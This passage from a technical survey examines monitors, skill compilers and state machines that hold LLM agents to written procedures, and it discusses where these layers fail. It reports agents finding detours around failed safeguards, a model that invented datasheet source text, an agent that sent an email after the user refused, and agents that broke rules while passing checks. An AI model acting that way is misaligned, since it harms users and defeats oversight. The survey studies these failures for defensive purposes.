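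The SkillSentry experiments do not measure adherence, so it is unclear how often the monitored agents followed the skill more closely and how often they succeeded because of extra advice. In SkillPlumber, a language model reads a trace without seeing the verifier's feedback and marks each instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run. Applying this method to SkillSentry's traces could show whether agents had been ignoring correct instructions or following ones that were wrong or incomplete.

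Lu and colleagues used two agents and four models to make the findings more general, repeated the evaluations to account for randomness, and found the improvements statistically significant. They state that SkillSentry can monitor several skills used one after another but does not work well when an agent keeps switching between interdependent steps of different skills.

Newer models have since replaced all four models. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes for a monitor to correct, and the gain was already somewhat smaller for GPT-5.4 than for Haiku 4.5. Guidance that fixes repeated mistakes could still help a newer model that makes few random ones, but testing this would require a new experiment.

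No independent group appears to have replicated the results. HEXIS and SkillPlumber both came out after SkillSentry, but neither was compared with it. A replication would be most informative if it published the outcome of every request in every evaluation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports pass@k beside pass^k. With those two figures for SkillSentry, readers could see how much of the gain came from requests that the agent had never passed.

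## Compiling a skill into a program

SkillSentry lets the model choose every action and blocks some of the wrong ones. Skill compilation instead translates a written skill into a program that fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only within them. A compiled detrending skill would always harmonize the data before filtering them, because the program would not start filtering until harmonizing had finished. If the program encodes the skill correctly, the model can no longer skip or reorder steps, so those deviations stop adding up over a long run, though mistakes within steps can still add up.

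Some parts of a skill suit a program better than others. In *Compile Away Uncertainty*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compile an operation only if its inputs, outputs and procedure are explicit and software can check its preconditions and result. *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to tasks that combine several skills, based on whether software can tell that an agent kept to a rule without judging the quality of its work. Taking logarithms before filtering passes both tests, but working out which two series a vague request refers to does not, so the model still makes that decision.

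### From a written requirement to code

Dantanarayana and colleagues explain their compiler, SIGIL, with a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the US law that protects health data. Before an agent sends protected health information to an outside company, the skill requires it to check that a business associate agreement is in place. This is a contract about how the company will handle the data. SIGIL turns the skill into a program in five stages:

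1. A model lists what the skill requires, permits and forbids, along with the conditions and the passage that supports each item. A model then compares the list with the skill and looks for omissions.
2. The model sorts the operations into three types. If the skill supplies a tool for an operation, such as looking up an agreement, the program will call that tool. If an operation needs interpretation, such as recognizing health information, the program will ask a model for the answer. If the skill leaves the steps of a subtask open, such as a clinical review, the program will hand the whole subtask to an agent.
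3. The model writes the procedure using 13 kinds of instruction. Each instruction states which data it reads and writes, and of what type.
4. SIGIL validates the instructions. Software checks, for example, that every value exists by the time an instruction reads it, while a model checks that the instructions match the skill. Compilation fails if errors remain after a limited number of repairs.
5. Fixed rules translate the instructions into a programming language called Jac. This stage uses no model, so it cannot reinterpret the skill.

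For the health-data rule, a simplified set of instructions looks like this:

```
SELECT(input; {PHI, NOT_PHI}) -> phi_status
BRANCH(phi_status)
    PHI:
        OBSERVE(agreement_registry) -> baa_status
        BRANCH(baa_status)
            valid:      ACT(payload; ThirdPartyService)
            otherwise:  RETURN(blocked)
    NOT_PHI:
        ...
```

`SELECT` makes the model choose between two labels, which here record whether the input contains protected health information (PHI). `OBSERVE` looks up the agreement, `ACT` sends the data and `RETURN` ends the procedure. Once the model chooses the PHI label, the program cannot reach `ACT` without a valid agreement, whatever the model writes later.

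However, if the model wrongly labels a patient's record as NOT_PHI, the program takes the other branch and never looks for an agreement. Validation also cannot prove that the model interpreted the skill correctly. If the first stage and the second reading both missed a requirement, a program that lacks it would still pass every check.

A compiled detrending skill could branch on the data's frequency in the same way and set the matching λ, instead of leaving that choice to the model.

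### Adherence with and without compilation

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills, including ones for privacy compliance, security audits, clinical reports and treatment plans. For all 11, doing the work correctly includes following the procedure. Each skill had three tasks, 33 in total, and every setup ran each task three times.

Agents that read the original SKILL.md file satisfied an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, the average was 100% for all four models tested: Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Programs compiled by two other models reached 96.4% to 100%.

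Improving the text helped much less. Dantanarayana and colleagues used GEPA to optimize adherence directly over 45 trials, which raised GPT-4o's average from 32.6% to 37.2%.

The 100% figure is high partly by construction, because it measures whether a step happened and a program can guarantee that it does. In the programs Opus 5 compiled, 83.7% of the requirements were part of the program's structure. This share includes steps where the program guarantees only that it will ask the model, not that the model will answer correctly.

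The other 16.3% remained instructions to the model, as in SKILL.md. An average of 100% means that the judge, GPT-5, found that all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, followed every such instruction in all 396 runs. Shorter, more focused prompts may explain part of this, but a lenient judge would produce the same result, and human experts did not check GPT-5's verdicts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that compiled programs carry out many more of the prescribed steps, but weaker evidence that they carry them out well.

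Compilation also cut the tokens used in each model call to between a quarter and a sixth, because the program supplied only the information needed for the current step. Over a whole run, three of the models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens, not counting those used to compile the skill. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many, because it had often stopped early when working from SKILL.md, while the program made it finish.

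SkillsBench separately tests whether the work itself improved, since its verifiers check results. Across all 87 tasks, the average share of verifier checks that agents passed rose by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. These figures give partial credit, so they can't be compared with the usual SkillsBench pass rates. An ordinary agent still decided when to call the compiled programs and what to give them. Opus 5 handed complete procedures to the programs, while GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called the programs one piece at a time.

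### HEXIS: running a skill as a state machine

HEXIS, by WorldBuilder013 and Li, compiles a skill into a finite-state machine that runs the task. SkillSentry instead uses such a machine to track an agent.

Each state performs one operation. It can call a tool, ask the model to produce something, or ask the model to choose a label from a fixed list. The state can read only the variables it declares as inputs, and it saves its result in other variables. Each state also has an ordered list of transitions, each with a condition called a guard. After the operation, the machine takes the first transition whose guard is true. If an operation fails, the machine moves to a fallback state, from which the surrounding software can retry or let the model work from the full skill.

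The machine for a benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics questions has 12 states and 19 transitions. In outline, a run goes as follows:

1. The model analyzes the question and selects an answer.
2. The model judges whether the answer covers the whole conclusion. If it does not, the machine returns to the selection once.
3. The model writes a command that saves the answer to a file, and the machine runs the command and reads the file back.
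4. The model compares the file with the selected answer. If they differ, the machine goes back to writing the file, up to twice.
5. The machine ends in a state called "verified" if they match, and "unverified" otherwise.

"Verified" here means only that the file contains the answer the model selected, so a wrong answer also ends as verified if the machine saves it correctly.

#### Checking every path

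Before accepting a machine, HEXIS checks its possible paths. Let Q(a) be the set of states that perform step a, let V be the verified end states, and let R(a) be all the states the machine could still reach from the start if someone deleted the states in Q(a). The rules are:

- Step a is required: V ∩ R(a) = ∅
- Step a must come before step b: Q(b) ∩ R(a) = ∅
- Step a is forbidden: Q(a) = ∅

For the detrending skill, HEXIS would delete the harmonizing state and check whether the machine could still reach the filtering state. If it could, some path would allow filtering without harmonizing, and HEXIS would reject the machine. This check covers paths that no run has taken yet, while a monitor checks only the current run.

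HEXIS also requires every variable that a state reads to have a value on every path to that state. A filtering state that reads `harmonized_data` would fail this check if one branch never created the variable. But neither check can verify that the harmonizing state works correctly.

#### Replaying earlier runs

A skill document may leave out steps that agents need in practice, so HEXIS uses traces to improve its first machine. It matches the tool calls and model outputs in a trace to existing states, and adds any missing states or transitions to a copy of the machine.

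HEXIS then replays the new trace and every trace it accepted earlier. During a replay, each state returns the output recorded in the trace, so HEXIS does not have to call the model or the tools again. The copy passes if it visits the matched states in the right order, avoids the fallback state and ends with the recorded outcome. If any replay fails, HEXIS tries once more to match the trace and discards it if that fails too.

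HEXIS might learn from a run on annual data and change the guard that selects λ. If the change sent earlier quarterly runs down the wrong path, their replays would fail, and HEXIS would keep the old machine. Replay cannot show that an accepted trace was good, because WorldBuilder013 and Li used both successful and failed runs, and the test checks only whether the machine reproduces them. Replay also does not test the instructions within a state, because the recorded output replaces the model's answer.

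WorldBuilder013 and Li prove a limit on how often a machine will fail to reproduce a new trace. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate after n accepted traces is at most

[2L ln(2C) + ln(1/δ)] / n,

where L is the length of the machine's description and C is the size of the vocabulary. The proof assumes independent traces and a deterministic model. It shows that more traces help, but the limit is too loose to be useful at the scale of the experiments. For a description of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it falls below 100% only after about 23,000 traces. The largest set of development tasks in the experiments had 487.

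### What control by the program adds

WorldBuilder013 and Li tested HEXIS with four models on four benchmarks covering spreadsheet editing, mathematics, data analysis, and questions about long collections of web pages. In 15 of 16 comparisons, HEXIS beat an agent that read the skill document, and it tied in the other. Its average success rate was 16.2 percentage points higher. Mathematics accounts for more than half of that difference, with gains of 31 to 38 points. Without mathematics, the average gain is about 10 points.

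The table breaks down the results of the test described earlier, in which qwen3.6-flash worked from the skill document, from the machine written out as instructions, or under the machine's control. Compliance is the share of runs that met all of the request's software-checkable requirements, such as file format and tool use.

| Benchmark | Success: skill document | Success: machine as text | Success: machine run by HEXIS | Compliance: skill document | Compliance: machine as text | Compliance: machine run by HEXIS |
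|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 45.6% | 63.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 44.6% | 33.9% | 76.9% | 45.5% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Data analysis | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Web pages | 7.8% | 11.8% | 21.6% | 33.3% | 19.6% | 96.1% |

On average, giving the model the machine as text instead of running the machine lowered success by 16.8 points and compliance by 28.0 points. The content was the same in both cases, so most of HEXIS's benefit for this model seems to come from not letting the model choose the next step.

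Compliance did not guarantee success. On spreadsheets, every HEXIS run complied fully, yet about a quarter failed. On web pages, 96.1% of runs complied and only 21.6% succeeded. The runs that complied but failed delivered a file in the right format with the wrong contents. Compliance here is also narrower than adherence, since it covers the user's request and not each step of the skill.

Improving a skill document still helps after the skill is compiled. When HEXIS compiled a spreadsheet skill that SkillOpt had revised, success rose from 75.4% to 84.2%. An agent that read the same revised document succeeded on 59.6% of tasks and used almost four times as many tokens. These results come from a single run of each test task, so they do not show whether compiled skills give the same result every time.

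### Compiled skills in repeated runs

Two other studies do measure this. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles procedures into artifact-driven workflows. An artifact is a named intermediate result, such as a risk score, and each step declares which artifacts it reads and which it produces.

One of their procedures sends patients to a complex-care program if they have a high risk score or a recent acute illness. An agent with the full text might read "or" as "and", or follow a request in a doctor's note for a different program. In the compiled version, the step that decides this receives only the risk score and the record of recent care. The compiler tests its translation by generating cases, having a model work through both the original and the compiled procedure, and comparing the results.

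On 488 cases from 11 fields, the compiled workflows succeeded 28 percentage points more often than the original text. Xu and colleagues also ran 25 medical cases ten times each. The share that passed all ten runs (pass^10) was about 72% with the compiled workflow and 16% with the text. Part of this difference comes from the compiled workflow's higher average pass rate, which was about 88%, compared with 51% for the text. Dividing pass^10 by the average pass rate gives about 0.82 for the compiled workflow and 0.31 for the text, which suggests that the compiled workflow was also much more consistent.

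The results depended on the quality of the translation. In an ablation on the medical cases, a compiler without its optimization and validation stages produced a workflow that solved none of the cases, while the original text solved 48%.

A compiled workflow can also do worse than the text it came from. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of cases with the text and 50% with the compiled workflow. Two other models also scored 50% with the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to steps that require judgment. The identical scores could also mean that the program makes the same mistakes whichever model it calls.

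SkillCompiler, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, compiles only some of a skill's operations and leaves the rest to the model. They ran each of 100 mathematics questions three times with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a skill revised by SkillOpt, the model answered correctly 64.7% of the time, but 32% of the questions had mixed results, meaning it got them right in some runs and wrong in others. With SkillCompiler, the figures were 78.7% and 11%. The higher success rate does not explain all of the drop in mixed results, because if every question were equally hard, it would reduce them only from about 68% to 50%.

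On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, SkillCompiler's success rate fell from 98.3% to 53.5% when the researchers disabled the component that writes programs. This drop probably overstates what the programs contribute, because the same model succeeded on 79.6% of tasks with no skill. The rest of the system seems to work badly without the programs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that compilation reduces uncertainty but does not eliminate it, because the model still makes every decision that depends on context.

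### Compiling from the text or from a run

A compiler that reads only the skill has to guess some details, such as column names or the format of a tool's results. In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this causes problems by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile a program for each of 84 SkillsBench tasks from only the request and the skills. On 32 tasks, a program visibly failed and the model had to finish the work itself. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without an error message, and nine of these tasks scored zero.

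SIGIL also compiles without traces, but it translates the general procedure and leaves the details of each task until the program runs. SkillCache, by Ni, Wang and colleagues, instead lets an agent complete the task normally first, then compiles the skill and that one trace into a mixture of programs and written steps. It replays the programs in a fresh copy of the environment before allowing their reuse. If a program fails later, the model takes over that step and the rest of the plan stays compiled.

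Sonnet 4.6 used 81% fewer tokens when it repeated the same requests with the compiled version, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 74% fewer. Average scores barely changed for either model.

Because the replay uses the original request, it can miss errors that appear only with other inputs. Suppose an agent detrends quarterly data, and the compiler hard-codes λ = 1600 into the program. The replay on the same data succeeds, but the program gives a wrong answer on annual data. Ni, Wang and colleagues found three compiled skills with this kind of error when they changed the inputs of some tasks.

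### Scripts for familiar requests

Weber and Taneja (2026), of the company Pheo, go further in *Making Agents More Consistent*. They propose that for requests an agent has handled before, it should replace its reasoning with a fixed script, which they call a habit. The original reasoning agent remains available for all other requests.

A component called the coverage guard decides whether a script applies to a new request. If the guard rejects a request that a script could have handled, the agent reasons through it as usual, which takes only extra time and tokens. If it accepts a request that the script cannot handle correctly, the script produces a wrong answer, and no model examines the request closely enough to catch the error. Weber and Taneja therefore want the guard to reject requests when it is unclear whether the script can handle them.

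#### Comparing a script with an agent that varies

A new script should do the same thing as the agent it replaces, but the agent does not behave the same way every time. Weber and Taneja propose using this variation to decide how much a script may differ from the agent. The system would have the agent repeat its earlier tasks several times and measure how much the new traces differ from the original ones. A script would pass if its traces were no further from the originals than the agent's repeats, according to a statistical test. Irreversible actions and other important ones would have to match exactly.

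If an agent always takes the same steps, a script that differs from them even slightly would fail the test. If the agent's traces vary so much that almost any script would pass, the system would mark the test as unusable for that kind of task. Weber and Taneja tested scripts and coverage guards, but not this whole admission process.

#### The text-to-SQL study

In their main experiment, four models each translated 42 questions about a database into the query language SQL, three times per question. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote identical queries all three times for 26 questions, GLM-4.6 for 13, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B-Thinking for 11 each. Weber and Taneja conclude that agents give inconsistent outputs on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks.

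This makes the agents sound less reliable than they were, because two SQL queries can be worded differently and return the same result. Each model answered between 76% and 86% of the questions correctly in all three runs. Sonnet 5's queries often varied, but the published rates imply that it was right in all three runs on 36 questions, in none on five, and in one on the remaining question.

The scripts answered all 42 questions correctly every time, but Weber and Taneja had written the questions themselves from 14 sentence patterns, varying only details such as names and numbers. When they reworded 40 questions, a guard that looked for fixed phrases matched none of them. This was safe because the reasoning agent would have handled all 40, but the scripts would have been useless.

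A second guard used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to match each question to a script and fill in the details. It accepted 39 of the 40 reworded questions, and one of those got a wrong answer (2.6%). With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 13%. The wrong answer was to a question about how many product-category support tickets the company had resolved. The guard chose the right script but entered the category as "product-category" instead of "product", so the query ran without an error and returned 0 instead of the correct answer, 19.

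Weber and Taneja then wrote 80 harder questions near the limits of what the scripts could do. The guard accepted 50 of them, and 13 of those (26%) got wrong answers. In nine of the 13, the guard again chose the right script but gave it a wrong value.

The proposed comparison of traces would have missed 11 of the 13 errors, because the traces record which tool the script called and the types of the values it supplied, but not the values. A query for "product" and a query for "product-category" therefore leave identical traces, which no setting of the statistical test can separate.

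### Why a deterministic error repeats

In a later experiment, Weber and Taneja gave the guard 456 inputs five times each. For each input, it chose the same script and values all five times. On the same inputs, a guard that chose the script and values in one step gave a wrong value in 51 cases, or about 11%.

The largest single fault was a wrong end date. Some scripts selected orders placed before a given end date, so a report on January needed 1 February. The guard supplied 31 January, which left out that day's orders. It made this mistake in all 51 places where a script needed such a date.

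Given the same input, a fixed script carries out the same operations with the same values, so it also repeats the same mistakes. For example, a script that sets the wrong end date for a monthly report would leave out the last day every month, and its reports would look consistent. An agent that chooses the end date on each run might get it right in some months, and the varying results might prompt someone to investigate.

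Such a script has perfect outcome consistency, like agent A in the earlier example, which always failed the same two tasks. But repeated runs can't remove its errors. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing any task, independently on each run, while a script always fails on a particular 10% of inputs. If a user runs each task three times and takes the majority answer, the agent's error rate falls to at most 2.8%, while the script's stays at 10%. Repeated runs also won't correct HEXIS or SIGIL if the compiler encodes a wrong value for λ.

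Repeating a run therefore cannot expose this kind of error. The script's answers have to be compared with another source, such as known answers or those of the original reasoning agent. Weber and Taneja suggest running the agent beside the script on a sample of requests, but they have not measured how many errors this would catch. If 2.6% of the script's answers were wrong and the agent checked 1% of requests, the sample would include about one wrong answer for every 3,800 requests the script handled.

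A deterministic error is easier to repair once found. Weber and Taneja told the component that fills in the values whether a script's date range included the end date, and the component then got all 51 dates right. Choosing the script first and filling in its values in a separate step raised the share of correct results from 88.8% to 95.2%, at 43% of the cost.

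## What a layer around the agent cannot see or correct

Monitors, guidance from traces and compiled programs all hold an agent to a procedure that someone wrote before the run. They generally can't detect whether that procedure suits the task, and most observe the agent's actions more easily than the results. Their interventions also change what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse.

### When the skill causes the failure

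*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* looks for failures caused by the skill itself by comparing pairs of runs. Both runs use Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness with the same task, data and verifier, and only the available skills differ. A pair is evidence against a skill if the run with that skill fails and the other run, with no skill or a similar one, passes. The tasks come from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of 490 software tasks. The researchers also added similar skills from public collections for more comparisons.

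They found 665 candidate cases, removed duplicates and doubtful ones, and inspected the rest by hand. That left 307 cases. In 182 of them the agent passed, but the skill more than doubled its tokens or its running time. The other 125 were failures:

| What went wrong with the skill | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
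| The agent saved its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent's software environment differed from the verifier's | 13 |
| Extra procedure used up the agent's budget | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

Only two failures came from a skill that did not apply to the task, so a filter for irrelevant skills would have prevented very few. In a more typical case, the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided net exports by GDP but left out the multiplication by 100 that the agent in the other run included. A monitor that checks only whether the agent did the calculation would accept this answer, and a program compiled with the wrong formula would repeat the mistake in every run.

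Enforcement could also make the expensive cases worse. In 67 of the 182, the extra cost came mainly from excessive testing and checking. If a skill lists such checks as required steps, a monitor like SkillSentry will not let the agent finish without them.

The study collects harmful cases and does not estimate how common they are. Each pair also compares one run with each skill, so some of the differences may be due to chance. An agent that passes a task half the time, whichever skill it has, would fail with the first skill and pass with the second in a quarter of comparisons. Inspecting the traces by hand should have removed some of these cases, but probably not all.

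The paper proposes that software compare the task with the skill before and during a run. It would extract the required fields, formats and file locations from the task, then warn when the skill's defaults conflict with them. For net exports, it could detect that the task requires a percentage but the skill produces a ratio. The researchers have not tested this. They built a tool that explains skill failures, and it identified the exact cause in 111 of the 125 cases. However, it works only after someone has confirmed that the skill caused the failure.

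### Safety rules that fail on ordinary requests

A skill's own safety rules can also be faulty. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 402 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Each skill had written rules such as "always ask before deleting". The test system wrote plausible user requests, ran the agent in a sandbox and varied the requests that brought it close to breaking a rule. It found at least one broken rule in 120 skills (29.9%).

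This figure measures how often a search can find a violation, not how often users would encounter one. The system tried up to 50 rounds of requests per skill, ran each request three times and combined the traces. Some requests put pressure on the agent, for instance by mentioning an emergency or saying that someone else had already agreed.

Many of the broken rules would be hard for any monitor to enforce. Some used words like "confirm" without defining them, and some covered one command but not another equally sensitive one. One payment skill prohibited collecting sensitive personal data, but its registration step required a name, an email address and a phone number. A monitor that enforced both requirements would block every registration.

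Reading the skill often does not reveal such problems. Claude Opus 4.6 rated every rule in 46 of the 120 skills as well written. A model that turns skills into steps for a monitor could easily miss the same problems. Li, Wen and colleagues advise skill authors to write rules that software can test, such as a rule that specifies the exact reply that counts as a confirmation. They did not test whether agents break fewer rules when skills are rewritten this way.

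### When the action matches but the result is wrong

SkillSentry matches commands and not their results, so it counts a step as done even if the command returns an empty table or reads the wrong file. Only the model looks at the result, and it often misses the problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%.

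*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. During development, one model gave correct values without ever opening the datasheet. A setting that forced its answers into a fixed format had also blocked its tool calls, so the model answered anyway and invented the source text. These runs passed a check of the values, and the problem was visible only in the log of tool calls.

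Ye and Lin then wrote two rules requiring the agent to open parts of the datasheet and to use either text search or table extraction. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 correct runs. They also caught all 50 faulty runs, but this is weak evidence of how well they detect faults, because Ye and Lin had created those runs by withholding the tools the rules require.

In a harder test, the tools worked but returned either nothing or the contents of a different datasheet. In 100 such runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, the agents gave an answer only eight times, and all eight answers were wrong. In six of the eight, the agent had accurately read a value from the wrong datasheet. Rules that check only which tools an agent called cannot detect this error.

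A check on content can detect a wrong datasheet. Ye and Lin searched the intended datasheet for the passage that the agent quoted as its source. The check flagged all 11 wrong-datasheet runs that contained a quotation. In five of these, the agent had already declined to answer, so the check could not separate harmful runs from harmless ones.

For the detrending skill, a program could open the saved data after the first step and confirm that both series have four values per year. After the filtering step, it could apply the HP filter itself with λ = 1600 and compare the results. This would catch an agent that used λ = 100, however it had written its code. But the agent would have to save its intermediate data, and someone would have to write a separate check for each step. If the check's author copies a wrong formula from the skill, the wrong result will pass the check.

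A check on the final state tests whether the agent's work had the intended effect. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a support agent that reports opening a ticket for a customer with duplicate charges. The guide recommends checking the state the agent changed, in this case by looking up the ticket, instead of relying on the agent's message.

Such a check cannot replace monitoring the steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found that 48 (83%) had broken at least one procedural rule. The most common violation, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, was minor. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for the more serious case of an agent reaching the right final state while violating a mandatory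 requirement.

### When a blocked agent takes another route

When an agent cannot continue one way, it often tries another, which may lack a safeguard. In one skill that Li, Wen and colleagues tested, the agent was supposed to publish a document with a command that required a confirmation flag. The command did not exist, so the agent published it through a different interface without confirmation.

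Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied this behavior in 756 runs with seven models. The 12 types of task involved editing files, uploading files and querying databases, and each required some protection first, such as a backup, a scan for sensitive content or an access check. In some runs, the researchers made either the protection service or a random service fail temporarily. These agents faced a broken service rather than a monitor's refusal, but in both cases the agent has to decide whether to retry, stop or find another way.

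| Condition | Runs that lost a required protection | Runs that dropped it after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 33.5% | – |
| Random failure | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Failure of the protection service | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Even when nothing failed, a third of the runs lacked a required protection, which means much of the problem is that agents skip steps in normal operation. When the protection service failed, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without it from the start in 25 of 36. Across all models, agents dropped a protection after a failure in 50 runs. They still completed the task in 39 of those, so a check for task completion alone would have passed them.

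A proposed system called Argus attaches each requirement to an effect instead of a particular step. Before a file leaves the computer, for example, Argus requires evidence that the file's current version has passed a scan and that the agent is allowed to send it to that destination. Any suitable scanner will do, but if the agent edits the file after the scan, the evidence no longer counts. SkillSentry, by contrast, never changes a completed step back to incomplete. Argus can also test an agent's new plan on copies of the files before the agent carries it out.

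In another 864 runs with four models, Ma and colleagues compared no defense, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on permitted alternatives. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defense. A correctly built gate should prevent such losses, so the effect on task completion is more informative. When the protection service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks with blocking alone and 64% with guidance. DeepSeek Flash rose from 78% to 100%, while the other two models improved less or already completed almost every task without guidance.

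A refusal should therefore include instructions on how the agent may continue. SkillSentry does part of this by naming the missing step, but a refused agent might still do the same work in a form the monitor does not recognize. Argus is similarly limited to protecting operations that pass through its gate.

### When stepping in does more harm than good

Even when no safeguard is at stake, an intervention can make a good run fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failure from an agent's steps. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing run's step as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

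Interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 64% to about 38% at best. GLM-4.7 did no better with them, and Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on its way to the right answer.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three numbers. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

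pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, p was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

They recommend running such a pilot before using any monitor that intervenes. However, in a pilot of 50 tasks with a failure rate of 89%, only about five tasks succeed in each round, so the estimate of d depends on very few runs. Ordinary variation between runs also affects r and d. If every task passed half the time and the intervention did nothing, comparing two rounds would still give 50% for both. A second round without intervention would show how much of the apparent effect is chance.

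SkillSentry did much better, possibly because its hints contain specific advice, while the critic's warning indicated only that failure was likely. But more detailed feedback does not always help. When a model-written explanation replaced the generic warning, success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B and fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

### Missing verifiers, interleaved skills and outdated guidance

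Checking a result requires an independent way to know what is correct, and often there is none. Ye and Lin had 37 claims from datasheets and an apparatus that could physically measure some of the components. The apparatus could confirm only two of the claims, and for those it showed only that a value lay within a broad range. A language model can judge runs instead, but its mistakes then enter the guidance.

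SkillSentry also does not work well on tasks that interleave several skills. For example, an agent might use the detrending skill together with one for writing reports, find an error in the data while drafting the report, and have to filter the series again. The detrending monitor has already marked filtering as complete, and the report monitor has no record that the report's figures are out of date. Lu and colleagues state this limit but do not measure it, and they suggest merging such skills into one.

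Guidance can also become outdated. Jiang and colleagues argue that changes in tools, interfaces and data formats can make a correct skill fail, and that few systems look for such changes in advance. For instance, if a new version of a library renamed its filter function, SkillSentry's pattern would no longer match, and the monitor would not let the agent finish. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies skills written for a particular software release, points out that an outdated skill may instead produce no error message to prompt a repair.

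Ye and Lin observed a silent change of this kind during their study. After an update to the server that hosted Qwen3.6-27B, the model stopped making proper tool calls when a tool's description was long. Every request still returned a success code, so the fault was visible only in the log of tool calls.

SkillSentry lost about 30% of its gain when the model changed in the transfer experiments. Nobody has measured the loss for a different agent or a new version of a tool. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents a monitor that identifies which of a skill's assumptions about its environment no longer holds, and recommends that developers review any suggested repair before using it. Retesting after every change, as Pan and colleagues advise, would be safer, but it could be expensive if SkillSentry had to relearn its guidance each time.

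### Letting an action through or stopping it

A monitor can also crash, and its developer has to decide in advance what happens then. SkillSentry lets the action through. This is a sensible choice for applying the HP filter, because the agent can recalculate the series from the original data if the command turns out to be wrong.

Nobody can undo a sent email. In one test by Li, Wen and colleagues, an agent showed the user a summary of an email and asked for confirmation. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by providing the details. A monitor that requires an explicit yes could prevent this. If that monitor crashes, blocking the email delays the user, while letting it through could send a message the user has just rejected.

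Stopping an action, like any other intervention, is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. If the action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the harm it could do must be more than 99 times the harm of delaying a correct action. Sending an email with confidential data could easily meet that condition, but running a filter command that the agent can repeat in a second would not.

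Developers sometimes make the wrong choice by accident. Li, Wen and colleagues found a smart-home skill whose script asked for confirmation before unlocking a door, but treated a failed prompt as a yes. The prompt needed someone at a keyboard, so it always failed when an agent ran the script.

Ma and colleagues tested the opposite rule in 112 scripted cases in which an agent's authorization had expired, changed or become impossible to check. Argus stopped all 112 actions when it rechecked the authorization just before each action, and none without the recheck. In Claude Code, a developer who wants to stop emails when a hook crashes has to change the default setting.
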